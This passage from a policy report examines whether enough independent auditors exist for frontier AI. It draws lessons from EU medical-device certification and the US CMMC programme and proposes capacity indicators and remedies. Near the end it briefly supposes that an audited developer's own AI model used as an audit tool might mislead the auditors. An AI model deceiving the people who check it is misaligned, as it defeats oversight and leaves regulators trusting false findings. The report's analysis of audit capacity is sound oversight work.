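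A backlog can also shrink because clients have given up. Team-NB's members issued 5,161 certificates in 2025, down from 5,565 in 2024, judging by the totals in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. RAPS cites a study by the consultancy EY that attributed the slowdown to the complexity of the rules and found that more than half of medical-device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges.

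Waiting times were long, but certifiers caused less than half of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60% of certifiers took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and a product together, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. An earlier survey, summarised in *Notified Body Survey on Certificates & Applications under the Medical Devices/IVD Regulation*, found that 71% took at least 13 months. On average, manufacturers were responsible for 58% of the time, and hiring more certification staff would do little to shorten that part.

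The number of certifiers was also a poor guide to how much choice a manufacturer had. By the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while 33 had issued fewer than 300 each. IPN reports that 26% of refusals happened because the certifier lacked approval for the kind of device involved. A manufacturer with an unusual product might therefore have few certifiers to choose from.

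A 2026 EU regulation has since set a maximum time for each step of certification, and the limits listed in I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* add up to 260 days. If they count only the certifier's share of the time, a typical 18-month case already meets them, because that share is 42%, or about 230 days. Slower certifiers will have to hire people, accept fewer clients or check less, and the time limits alone don't show which they choose.

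### Defence contractors in the United States

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in 2020, after its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently protecting sensitive information. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information would need a private organisation to check them against 110 security requirements every three years. The Pentagon planned to start including this condition widely in new contracts on 10 November 2026.

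GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. By August there were more than 110 organisations and more than 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the organisations. The number of assessors had grown by over 70% and organisations by only about 20%, so a regulator who counted only organisations would have missed most of the growth.

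The Pentagon expected that 80,000 contractors might need an assessment, according to iQuasar's *Pentagon publishes final rule implementing CMMC*. CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, put the number at 118,000. By August, about 2,000 contractors had a certificate.

ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the assessors nevertheless completed only 125 certifications in February 2026, or 8% of the 1,496 they had capacity for. ISI Defense, which advises contractors, says its potential clients were not ready for certification, so assessors were busy with advice and practice assessments instead.

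That 8% compares capacity with the work contractors had ordered. If 80,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, assessors would have to complete about 2,200 a month, or 149% of the stated capacity.

The stated capacity also looks too high. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so the 633 assessors in December could form at most 211 teams, and each team would have to finish about seven assessments a month to reach the stated 1,496. If each team could finish two a month, February's utilisation would have been about 30%, and the pool could have met less than a fifth of the eventual demand.

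Reports of waiting times conflicted. CyberSheath said assessors were taking bookings six to nine months ahead. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) described long waits as a problem in May, but two people in the business disagreed. One, Thomas Graham of the assessment firm Redspin, told ExecutiveGov that his company's next opening was around November, though earlier slots often came up. A six-month wait may be reasonable for a contractor that is still preparing, but it is too long for one that needs a certificate to bid next month.

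GAO warned in March that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials answered that private capacity was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers wouldn't fix the underlying problem and that granting too many could defeat the purpose of the programme.

On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the November requirement. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said there weren't enough assessors to do the work in time (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). But in the formal announcement, officials blamed costs and bureaucracy and didn't mention the number of assessors (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026), so a larger pool might not have saved the requirement.

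For now, contractors mostly assess themselves, and the government checks some of them. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,100-plus responses to a consultation supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms. The pause was still in force on 2 November, according to Agency, a compliance company.

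The Cyber AB, whose work depends on the programme, believes there would have been enough assessors by the end of 2028. It wants the Pentagon to replace a months-long government background check that delays new assessors. It also wants to cut the minimum team from three assessors to two, because many small contractors have simple systems. This may be sensible, but it would raise the number of possible teams from about 366 to 550 without adding any assessors. A capacity figure therefore means little without the team size and the work each team must do.

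Even the count of assessors may need checking. In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not effectively carried out the procedures for checking assessment organisations' eligibility, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The inspector general recommended, among other things, verifying the employment status of the assessors at every organisation already authorised. An AI regulator could overcount assessors if several auditors listed the same specialist as a member of staff.

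### Which warning signs came first

In both programmes, an early sign of trouble was that few of the firms that would eventually need a certificate had applied. Queues can be short at this stage because most clients haven't joined them. Team-NB's members had received 1,661 medical-device applications in 2020 and 25,978 by the end of 2025, according to *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*. In the American programme, assessors were completing about 125 certifications a month, when meeting the full requirement would have taken more than 2,000.

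Slow approval of new certifiers was also visible early on. Three years after the EU adopted its regulation, only 18 certifiers had qualified. In December 2025, 28 American organisations were waiting for authorisation, and half of them had not yet had the required government assessment.

Waiting times were less useful as a warning. They rose only after clients had applied, and it was hard to tell whether long waits came from a shortage of certifiers or from poor preparation by clients.

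These are only two cases, both well known because they ran into trouble. A programme with few early applications and slow approvals might still be ready on time, so these signs justify a closer look rather than an automatic delay. For the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, an official could ask by mid-2027 whether each developer has signed a contract with an auditor and which people that auditor has reserved for the work.

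### Why a small number of clients changes the test

Frontier AI auditors have perhaps eight clients, compared with 80,000 in the American programme. With so few clients, the average wait is a poor measure of capacity. If seven developers wait two weeks for an auditor and the eighth waits 30, the average is five and a half weeks, which sounds tolerable, but the eighth developer might have the most dangerous model.

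Because there are so few developers, a regulator can also use a much better method, one that would be difficult with 80,000 contractors. It can ask each developer to name two auditors that could start on a given date, then ask those auditors to confirm that they have the staff and no conflict of interest. A list of the people and dates would show whether three developers were relying on the same team.

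AI auditors also lack a fixed list of requirements like the 110 that defence assessors check. A defence assessor who skipped 30 of them would leave an obvious gap in the record, but an AI auditor could examine fewer internal models than planned without leaving one, unless the planned scope had been recorded.

A shortage of AI auditors would probably also take longer to fix than a shortage of defence assessors. The number of defence assessors rose by more than 70% in eight months, partly because many people already had cybersecurity experience. METR has had trouble hiring even at very high salaries. A warning six months before a deadline might therefore be enough for defence contractors but too late for frontier AI.

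Cost is less of a problem in AI than in defence contracting. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of American defence contractors, and many objected to the price of an assessment, which the Pentagon estimated at up to $117,768. A frontier developer can afford an audit, so if it did not order one, the reason would more likely be reluctance or a lack of auditors.

### Who could monitor the pool

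Article 27 of EU Regulation 537/2014 already requires this kind of monitoring for company audits. National authorities must regularly examine the market for auditing public-interest entities such as banks. They must assess how concentrated the market is, including within particular industries, and how well companies' audit committees perform. They must also consider whether poor work could cause an audit firm to fail, whether its loss would disrupt other audits, and what could reduce these risks.

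The authorities have to report at least every three years, and the European Commission combines their findings into an EU-wide report. A regulator could use the same list of subjects for frontier AI but would need more frequent reports. Three years before December 2026, METR had worked with frontier models mainly in informal pilots, and no US state required frontier AI audits. The rule also depends on data that AI auditors don't yet provide, such as the fees needed to calculate market shares.

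Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quantity and quality of AI audits and auditors. Quarterly reports would be frequent enough to catch a sudden loss of staff, but the figures would fluctuate. The example's 32 engagements a year average eight a quarter, so one late audit would lower a quarter's on-time rate from 100% to 87.5%. It would be better to publish the individual delays each quarter and calculate rates over a full year.

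Developers that paid for the analysis might want it to find a severe shortage of auditors if they hoped to postpone a new law. Auditors looking for grants might want the same result, while a legislator who had promised audits might want it to find ample capacity. Publishing the underlying counts would make these biases easier to spot.

Monitoring could also determine when a stricter law takes effect. U.S. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were writing a bill that would rely on independent auditors. Jacobs said the government would do some of the work until enough private auditors were ready. They hadn't released the text by mid-November. Such a law would need to define "ready". Officials could require the pool to pass the five tests for two quarters in a row, rather than count licensed firms, which would be a poor measure.

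### Indicators and warning levels

The warning levels below are judgements, and nobody has tested them on AI audits. The levels for utilisation and largest share follow from the earlier calculations on queues and the loss of one firm. The others are starting points that a regulator should revise after collecting a year or two of data.

| Indicator | Data source | Proposed warning level | Likely misreading |
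|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Auditors' time records, plus a list of audits the law will require in the next two years | Above 80% over a year, overall or in any specialism | A low figure may mean that developers haven't booked yet or that audits have become shallower |
| Waiting time | Dates on which a developer asks for an audit, is ready for it, and sees it start | More than 8 weeks for any developer that is ready | A long wait may be the developer's fault, and an average can hide one very long wait |
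| Refused engagements | Reports from both developers and auditors, with reasons | Two auditors refuse the same developer within a year for lack of staff or skill | Zero refusals may mean that developers don't ask auditors they expect to be busy |
| Choice-set size | Each developer's list of eligible auditors, checked against conflicts and free staff | Fewer than two for any developer | Several developers may be counting the same free team |
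| Largest share | Each auditor's share of the pool's capacity in person-weeks | Above 20% | A low share may hide a subcontractor that every auditor uses |
| Staff turnover | Auditors' staff records, including where people go | Above 20% a year, or any departure that leaves a specialism with one provider | Someone who joins another auditor is still in the pool, unlike someone who joins a developer |
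| Hours per audit | Time records by task, for audits of the same depth | A fall of more than 20% without a documented reason | Better tools can cut hours without making an audit worse |
| Repeat-audit agreement | A second team repeats a random sample of audits | The second team finds a serious fault that the first missed in two of six repeats | High agreement may mean that both teams used the same flawed test |

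The eight-week limit comes from the Massachusetts proposal, which would require a risk evaluation about every 17 weeks. A team of six needs almost seven weeks to do 40 person-weeks of work, so an eight-week wait would leave about two of the 17 weeks for delays.

Reaching the level set for repeat audits should trigger an investigation, because six repeats are too few to prove that audit quality has fallen. Suppose that in 20% of repeats, the second team normally finds a serious fault that good auditors missed. Two or more such misses would then turn up in six repeats about 34% of the time, even if quality hadn't changed. If the normal rate were 5%, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

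Some indicators are much more informative in pairs. If waiting times fall while hours per audit stay the same, the likely cause is more auditing capacity or lower demand. If both fall, auditors may be clearing the queue by doing less work on each audit, which makes repeat audits more important.

Auditors might also manipulate any figure that affects their licence or income. An auditor with a target for hours could spend longer on easy tasks, and a developer that wanted a delay could request auditors it knew were busy. Collecting the same facts from auditors and developers would make such manipulation harder. For example, a regulator could compare an auditor's list of refusals with the requests that developers say they sent.

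### What data exist for AI today

Nobody publishes a complete set of these indicators for frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have named their main outside evaluators, and METR has given start and finish dates for some of its reviews. These disclosures show who does the work and sometimes how long it takes, but not how many requests auditors turned away.

Outsiders can roughly estimate labour in a few cases. Apollo Research has announced a team of six for its four-month assessment at OpenAI. If all six work full time, the assessment takes about 104 person-weeks, more than the 88 assumed for an AAL-2 audit, although their assignment is much narrower. The team sizes for METR's first sabotage review and Transluce's work at OpenAI aren't public. Without knowing the hours spent on comparable audits, outsiders can't tell whether reviews are becoming shallower.

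The published lists of evaluators only partly show which auditors a developer could choose from. OpenAI's four assessors, for example, aren't four alternatives for the same job. The lists also leave out auditors that a developer could hire but hasn't approached. There is no public register of conflicts of interest that would let outsiders work out the rest.

The press has reported METR's total headcount, but there are no public figures for how much staff time is available for audits or how many audit staff leave each year. No second auditor has publicly repeated a complete frontier AI audit with the same access, although METR has reviewed Anthropic's own conclusions several times.

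Most of the missing data would be easy to collect. Auditors already need to know which of their staff are free, and developers know whom they have asked. The EU could also count how often companies use its Code of Practice's exception for those that can't find a qualified evaluator. Repeat audits are harder to arrange because they need the same scarce experts as the original work.

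## What could enlarge or protect the pool

Most remedies for a shortage of auditors make it slightly worse at first, because starting training courses, new audit firms and government testing teams takes experienced people away from audits. A regulator should therefore find out what is scarce before choosing a remedy. A grant for new firms won't achieve much if every firm is waiting for the same biosecurity expert. The delays given below are mostly judgements, because frontier AI auditing is too new to have its own track record.

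### More people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that British firms mostly train their AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. It also found no clear route into the job.

Some courses already train people to audit AI. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) names BABL AI and ForHumanity, which train and certify AI auditors, as well as professional associations for privacy specialists and for algorithm auditors. ISACA, a professional body for people who audit computer systems, is adding a credential in AI governance (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). Some of these courses are for staff who manage AI risks inside their own company, which is a different job from auditing a frontier developer. There seem to be no public figures on how many places the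 courses offer or how many graduates went on to examine a frontier developer, so it is hard to tell whether the courses have enlarged the pool.

Trainees can also learn by joining real audits, but this takes up their colleagues' time. Suppose 40 experienced staff each take on one trainee and spend a fifth of their audit time teaching. Until the trainees can do useful work, the pool completes 20% less audit work. Once each trainee does half as much as an experienced colleague, the pool completes 30% more than it did originally, even if the teaching continues. Audits in Illinois begin in 2028, so the initial dip would do little harm there in early 2027 but a lot a year later.

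Universities could supply people sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving extra training to professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. Some could probably start within a year. A researcher who spent one day a week on audits would supply about nine person-weeks a year. The eight-developer example would need nearly 190 such people for all its work, but only 24 for its biosecurity work. Part-time academics would therefore help more with a shortage of one rare skill than with a general shortage.

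Academics have conflicts of interest too. A graduate student who hopes to work for a developer may not want to annoy it, and a professor may depend on its research grants. Academics also need to publish, and they can't publish most audit findings.

Higher pay could bring people in within months. If the cost of each auditor in the example rose from $500,000 to $750,000 a year, each developer's yearly bill would rise from about $2.4 million to $3.5 million, which a company with $500 million in revenue could afford. But the pool doesn't grow if the money only moves people between audit organizations, and developers can raise their own offers in response. METR already advertises very high salaries and still has trouble hiring. An audit organization that refuses developers' money would also need donors to fund the increase.

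Former employees of developers have the most relevant experience and could be useful almost immediately if conflict-of-interest rules allowed it. However, many of the best candidates probably work on a developer's safety team, and each one who leaves weakens that team until the developer finds a replacement. Moving ten of them to an auditor is much faster than training ten newcomers, but it adds less to the total number of people working on safety.

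### More firms

If six people left METR to start their own firm, the pool would gain an auditing firm but no staff, so the average queue would not get shorter. The split could still be worthwhile, because developers would have another auditor to choose from and the loss of any one firm would matter less.

Governments and donors can help pay new firms' start-up costs. The British government set aside £11 million for new ways of checking highly capable AI, and planned to open applications in spring 2026. At the labour costs in the example, this would employ about 30 people for one year. But the fund pays for tools and methods, so it may not create any new auditors. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would help fund auditors. A new firm would probably need at least a year to hire staff, secure its systems and persuade a developer to trust it. A fund that supported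 most of the new firms would also be a single point of failure.

Britain also shows that a large assurance industry can have few people who do this kind of work. According to the UK government, more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 people there check AI systems in some way, but independent firms are a fairly small part of the market. Providers still report trouble finding people with the full range of skills.

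New firms need customers as well as grants. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted the EU's Code of Practice to require outside assessments by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They expected this to give new firms enough certainty to enter the market. It probably would have helped, but four weeks is too short. Even in a healthy pool, a developer may wait two or three weeks for a free team. A developer that wanted an exemption could search when it knew the qualified assessors were busy, and one that became free in the fifth week would get no work.

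Partnerships between large professional firms and AI specialists could form faster than new firms. The large firm would bring money, secure systems and people who know how to check documents, leaving the specialists free to test models. If checking documents took up half of an 88-week audit, the same specialists could take part in twice as many audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that such teams may blur who is responsible for what and struggle to keep quality consistent. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed preferred teams of deep specialists to individual generalists, but a lawyer and an engineer on such a team still have to understand each other well enough to turn a legal rule into a test.

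Accountancy also has a shortage. In ICAEW's *Is the world really running out of auditors?*, Hilde Blomme of Accountancy Europe, which represents the profession, says the number of auditors is falling in many European countries. In some, more are retiring than joining. Large firms may suffer less because recruits prefer them, but they might have few experienced people to spare.

### Protection from lawsuits

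Legal protection could bring back auditors who avoid the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. Full protection would have to wait for a law to pass, but developers could provide some of it within weeks by promising in their contracts not to retaliate against auditors who report problems in good faith.

The Great American AI Act draft would make licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The summary mentions no exception for careless work. It also doesn't make clear whether the immunity would apply if a developer sued its auditor over an honest report.

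Brundage and colleagues prefer a narrower protection for auditors who follow established good practice, handle secrets responsibly and stay within agreed rules for testing. A court could decide afterwards whether an auditor had done so. They also want to avoid leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover. Conditional protection seems the better design, because blanket immunity would remove one of the few penalties for a careless audit. But it leaves some uncertainty, especially while good practice is still unsettled, and a very small auditor could win its case and still go bankrupt from legal fees.

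The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls for licensed auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether the biggest developers' safety measures are good enough. If a model that an IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, the government would have to revoke the IVO's licence, unless the IVO showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give auditors a strong reason to look hard and write everything down. But even excellent auditors miss some faults, and in a pool of five, one missed fault could remove a fifth of the firms just as demand for investigations rose. Suspending the auditor from new work during an inquiry would be less likely than revocation to leave its other clients without an audit.

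### Accreditation as training and as a barrier

An accreditation scheme can show newcomers what to learn and help developers recognise a competent auditor. It can also exclude competent people who lack the time or money to apply. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the scheme's requirements and how early it becomes compulsory.

The UK government considered registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that firms use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals and judged the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a method might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not, and would make it harder to change. The roadmap cites as a warning the certification of cybersecurity products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the price kept many firms out.

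Even the British plan for individuals will take years. In its first year, a group of professional bodies and other organisations was to write a voluntary code of ethics and help define the necessary skills. It would work on a professional certificate or register only after that. This is slow, but requiring a licence before anyone had agreed on the skills could have shut out many of the people who are creating the profession.

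Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, testing, standards or training. Nearly all thought some kind of certification would help, but they disagreed about who should run it, and many recommended their own organisation. Broad, simple requirements would let more people qualify, but the certificate would be less informative about what they can do. Requiring practical experience would make it more informative, but newcomers can't get that experience until they are hired.

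One interviewee proposed separate layers for newcomers and experienced practitioners. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme for frontier AI, with a basic qualification and extra endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. People without a qualification could still join audits in limited roles, which matters a lot for the size of the pool because it gives trainees a way to gain experience. The endorsements would also let a regulator count biosecurity specialists separately from other auditors.

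Certificates would have to expire quickly. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for testing AI agents, which act with some independence, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is roughly right, someone who qualified on chatbots would have to learn most of the job again. Experienced auditors may also see no reason to apply, in which case holding a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

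Competition between certificate providers is another danger. Tech Policy Press's *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that more programmes are likely to appear and compete. An easy course would attract more students than a hard one, so the number of certified auditors could grow quickly without any gain in audit capacity. An oversight body could set a common minimum standard, but it would need to check graduates' work as well as their exam results.

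### Public audit staff

Governments could employ more auditors themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of inspection to find out when governments do this. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

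The study scored each case on how uncertain and severe the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information was and how concentrated the industry was. It then compared these scores with the government's role in designing audits, collecting and judging evidence, and overseeing private auditors. Governments did more of this work where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated. In aviation, the government takes part at every step. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks those bodies.

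Stein and colleagues would divide AI audits in the same way. Government staff, or experts the government appoints, would do the most sensitive tests, which require access to a model's inner workings and may reveal how to misuse it. Private firms could check governance, most security measures and performance on standard tests, under government oversight. One advantage is that government staff can hold security clearances and see classified information about weapons. But the study describes what governments do without measuring whether it works, so it can't establish that this division would improve AI audits.

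Stein and colleagues also estimate that a government closely involved in AI audits might need hundreds of audit staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They counted the relevant public employees in each industry and scaled the counts to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Adjusted to the size of the AI industry |
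|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices and accounting | About 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

Stein and colleagues rightly call this a first, simplistic estimate. The highest figure comes from multiplying 40 people by as much as 50. The method also ties staff to revenue, which has little to do with the number of audits. If the AI industry grew to $100 billion with the same eight developers, the aviation figure would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600. "Hundreds" is several times the 79 staff in the eight-developer example, partly because Stein and colleagues assume testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. The estimate is more useful for warning against a token office of ten than for setting a hiring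 target.

The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and let it pay critical technical experts more than the normal federal scale. At $500,000 each, that would pay for 200 people, but the centre would also have to write standards and study AI security. The Cato Institute points out that the centre would evaluate models itself and manage the private auditors. It would therefore license firms that compete with it for staff.

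The bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are writing would use public staff as a substitute until there is what Jacobs called "a real IVO ecosystem". In her remarks to Irwin, Jacobs did not specify which work the government would do or what would end the transition.

Suppose the government did all the risk evaluations in the eight-developer example, leaving the annual audits to private firms. The private firms would need 33 staff instead of 79, but the government would need the other 46. Hiring those 46 from existing auditors wouldn't enlarge the pool. Public staff help most when they come from places where private auditors can't easily recruit, such as the national laboratories.

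According to Irwin, most people working on these proposals assume that government is too slow for this job and that politics would interfere with hiring. States also have less money than the federal government. A temporary service can become hard to end, because a developer that gets free government evaluations has no reason to pay a private auditor. The law could avoid this by requiring developers to pay the market price from the first day, and by transferring each kind of evaluation to private firms once they can do it.

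### Phased duties and shared audits

Legislators can also require fewer evaluations at first. If the eight developers each had one risk evaluation in the first year instead of three, the auditors would need 49 staff instead of 79. They could hire the other 30 before the full schedule began. This is the quickest large reduction available, because it only requires amending a law that hasn't yet taken effect.

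The FRONTIER Act sets its duties by company size. A developer would need a yearly compliance audit if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need the deeper assessment by an IVO. This would save scarce experts for the largest companies. Desai worries that expensive assurance could exclude smaller developers, and the lower tier partly addresses that concern. But a company with a very capable model and no product to sell would escape both duties.

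The timing is less carefully planned. Developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and hire someone to audit whether they follow them within the same one-year period, so some of the first audits would have hardly any conduct to check.

Phasing leaves some risks unexamined for longer. It can also discourage hiring if auditors expect the government to postpone the next phase, as the EU did with medical devices. Fixed dates in the law would help, along with a rule that only a measured shortage of auditors can change them.

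Fewer auditors would be needed if several states accepted the same audit. If ten states each required a separate 40-week compliance audit of all eight developers, the work would take about 150 staff. If all ten accepted one audit of each developer, it would take 15. The Great American AI Act draft moves in this direction by letting state attorneys general receive the same audit reports as the federal government. States with similar laws could agree within a year to accept each other's audits, though some might have to change their laws first. An auditor's mistake could then go unnoticed in ten states at once, so states could assign some of the freed staff to a second team that repeats some of the work. Groves and colleagues discuss similar recognition for certificates, so that an auditor wouldn't have to qualify again in every jurisdiction.

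Shared test facilities would save work that auditors now duplicate. In the earlier calculation, reusing half of each risk evaluation reduced the staff needed from 79 to 59. The draft act would create a programme through which national laboratories, other public bodies and companies could test AI systems together and develop automated tests. Laboratories would normally charge for their resources, so small auditors might still need grants. A fault in a national facility could also stop every auditor's testing, as the configuration error at Irregular stopped testing at several developers.

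In the longer run, shared technology might also help small auditors that can't afford strong security. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried testing a model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the developer's and auditor's secrets from each other. According to Brundage and colleagues, such tests have so far worked only on a small language model, and the method must become far more efficient before it can handle frontier models.

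### Fewer hours or more people

Halving the work has almost the same effect on the queue as doubling the staff, for example in the earlier case of a pool with only 40 staff for the eight developers.

| | Now | Twice the staff | Half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Person-weeks needed | 1,664 | 1,664 | 832 |
| Person-weeks available | 1,056 | 2,112 | 1,056 |
| Utilisation | 158% | 79% | 79% |
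| Average wait for a team of six | Keeps growing | About 2 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| Average length of a job | 9 weeks | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |

If each audit took half the work, an average job would be finished about seven weeks after the request, compared with 11 weeks if the pool doubled its staff from 40 to 80. Halving the work would also avoid the $20 million a year that 40 more people would cost. But the smaller pool would be more fragile, because each resignation would remove twice as large a share of its capacity and shorter audits don't provide a second biosecurity expert. The comparison also assumes that shorter audits are just as good.

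AI tools are the most plausible way to cut hours without cutting quality, and auditors can use them now, but they will find it hard to halve the work with reading tools alone. Suppose an audit takes 88 person-weeks, half of them spent reading and sorting, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The audit still takes about 48 person-weeks, because interviews, judgement and arguments with the developer take as long as before. Eight person-weeks of checking the AI's work would bring the total to about 56. To save more, auditors would have to automate other parts of the job, such as running tests and watching for changes between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever possible, partly so that others can repeat them.

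If all auditors use the same AI model, they share its blind spots. In the earlier example, three independent auditors each missed a serious fault 20% of the time, and all three missed it 0.8% of the time. Suppose they use the same AI model to choose which documents to read. Each auditor's miss rate falls to 15%, but 10 of those 15 percentage points come from cases where the model discards the crucial document. All three auditors miss the fault in those cases, so the rate at which they all miss it rises from 0.8% to at least 10%.

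> Chance that all three miss the fault = 0.10 + 0.05³ = about 10%

Every auditor has improved, but the three together are now more than ten times as likely to miss the fault. No single auditor would notice this from its own results.

Auditors could use different models, although experiments with AI-written code suggest that models from different companies still make many of the same errors. They could also have people read a random sample of the documents the AI discarded, which would reveal some of its blind spots. Using the audited developer's own model is riskier because it might mislead the auditors, and METR could not rule this out in its Hugging Face inquiry. A competitor's model would avoid that problem, but the audited developer might refuse to let its secrets pass through a competitor's systems. An open model running on the auditor's own computers would address both concerns, if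 it were capable enough.

### Preparing for the loss of an auditor

Auditors already have reserve capacity because they spend part of their time on research. Suppose five equal firms spend 60% of their working time on audits and one of them closes. The other four can replace all its work by raising their share to 75%, without hiring anyone or rushing the audits. They could do this almost immediately if their researchers also know how to audit and have no conflict of interest with the developer. With less research, their tests would gradually go out of date, so the arrangement could last for months but not years. Regulators could ask each auditor to name the staff it would move from research to audits.

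A permanent reserve costs more. To keep the four remaining firms at or below 90% utilisation, the pool would need about 88 staff instead of 79. The extra nine would cost $4.5 million a year, or about $560,000 for each developer. An auditor has little reason to pay for idle staff who mainly protect its competitors' clients, so developers or a public fund would have to pay a standby fee. Stein and colleagues suggest a cheaper version for government audits, using a list of accredited outside experts with contracts agreed in advance. With any such list, a single disaster could lead everyone to call the same experts at once.

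A developer can also prepare a specific replacement by putting a second auditor through background checks and a security review and signing a contract with it, without yet giving it any secrets. This might take a few months and would remove some of the delay if the main auditor left.

The replacement would also need a record of what the previous auditor did. Brundage and colleagues want reports and documentation good enough for another auditor, with the same access, to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. A handover file could add a list of unanswered questions and the names of the staff who know the answers. In the earlier four-firm example, the time spent learning about new clients raised the shortage from 100 person-weeks to 183. If a good file halved that time, the shortage would be about 140 person-weeks.

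Brundage and colleagues make an exception for evaluation techniques that are unique to one auditor. These techniques are probably the hardest to replace. A regulator could ask the auditor to deposit a description of them that others may open only if the auditor closes. The file would be valuable to thieves, so it should stay on the developer's premises or in similarly secure storage. It could also pass on the old auditor's mistakes, so the new auditor should run some tests before reading the old conclusions.

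Files can't replace a rare expert, and SecureBio is the only biosecurity specialist among the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named. A second provider might be idle for most of the year, but a university or public laboratory could employ a backup expert and release them for audits when needed. Finding someone suitable might take a few months, while training a biologist to test frontier models could take much longer. The expert should also do some real audits each year, because someone who has only been on standby may not know the current models.

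### Which measures fit which shortage

The table assumes that regulators, developers and auditors start now. Measures that need a new law are in the right-hand column, unless a developer or auditor could begin them without one.

| Shortage | Could help within one year | Would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few audit staff overall | Higher pay, part-time academics, AI tools for reading and sorting | Training programmes, public audit staff, phased duties in new laws |
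| Too few experts in one subject | Contracts with universities and public laboratories | Specialist training with its own endorsement |
| Too few separate firms | Partnerships between large firms and specialists | Start-up funding, layered accreditation |
| One developer has too few eligible auditors | Keeping a second auditor free of conflicts, with its security review complete | New firms that have no ties to that developer |
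| Auditors refuse the riskiest work | Contract terms that protect honest findings | Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice |
| Several states demand the same work | Informal sharing of audit reports | Laws that accept one audit in every state |
| Sudden demand after a release or incident | Moving research staff to audits, a list of experts on call | A permanent paid reserve |
| Nobody could replace a lost auditor in time | Handover files, standby contracts | Enough spare staff in at least five firms |
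| Auditors share the same blind spots | Different AI models, human checks of what the AI discarded | Separately developed tests and sources of evidence |
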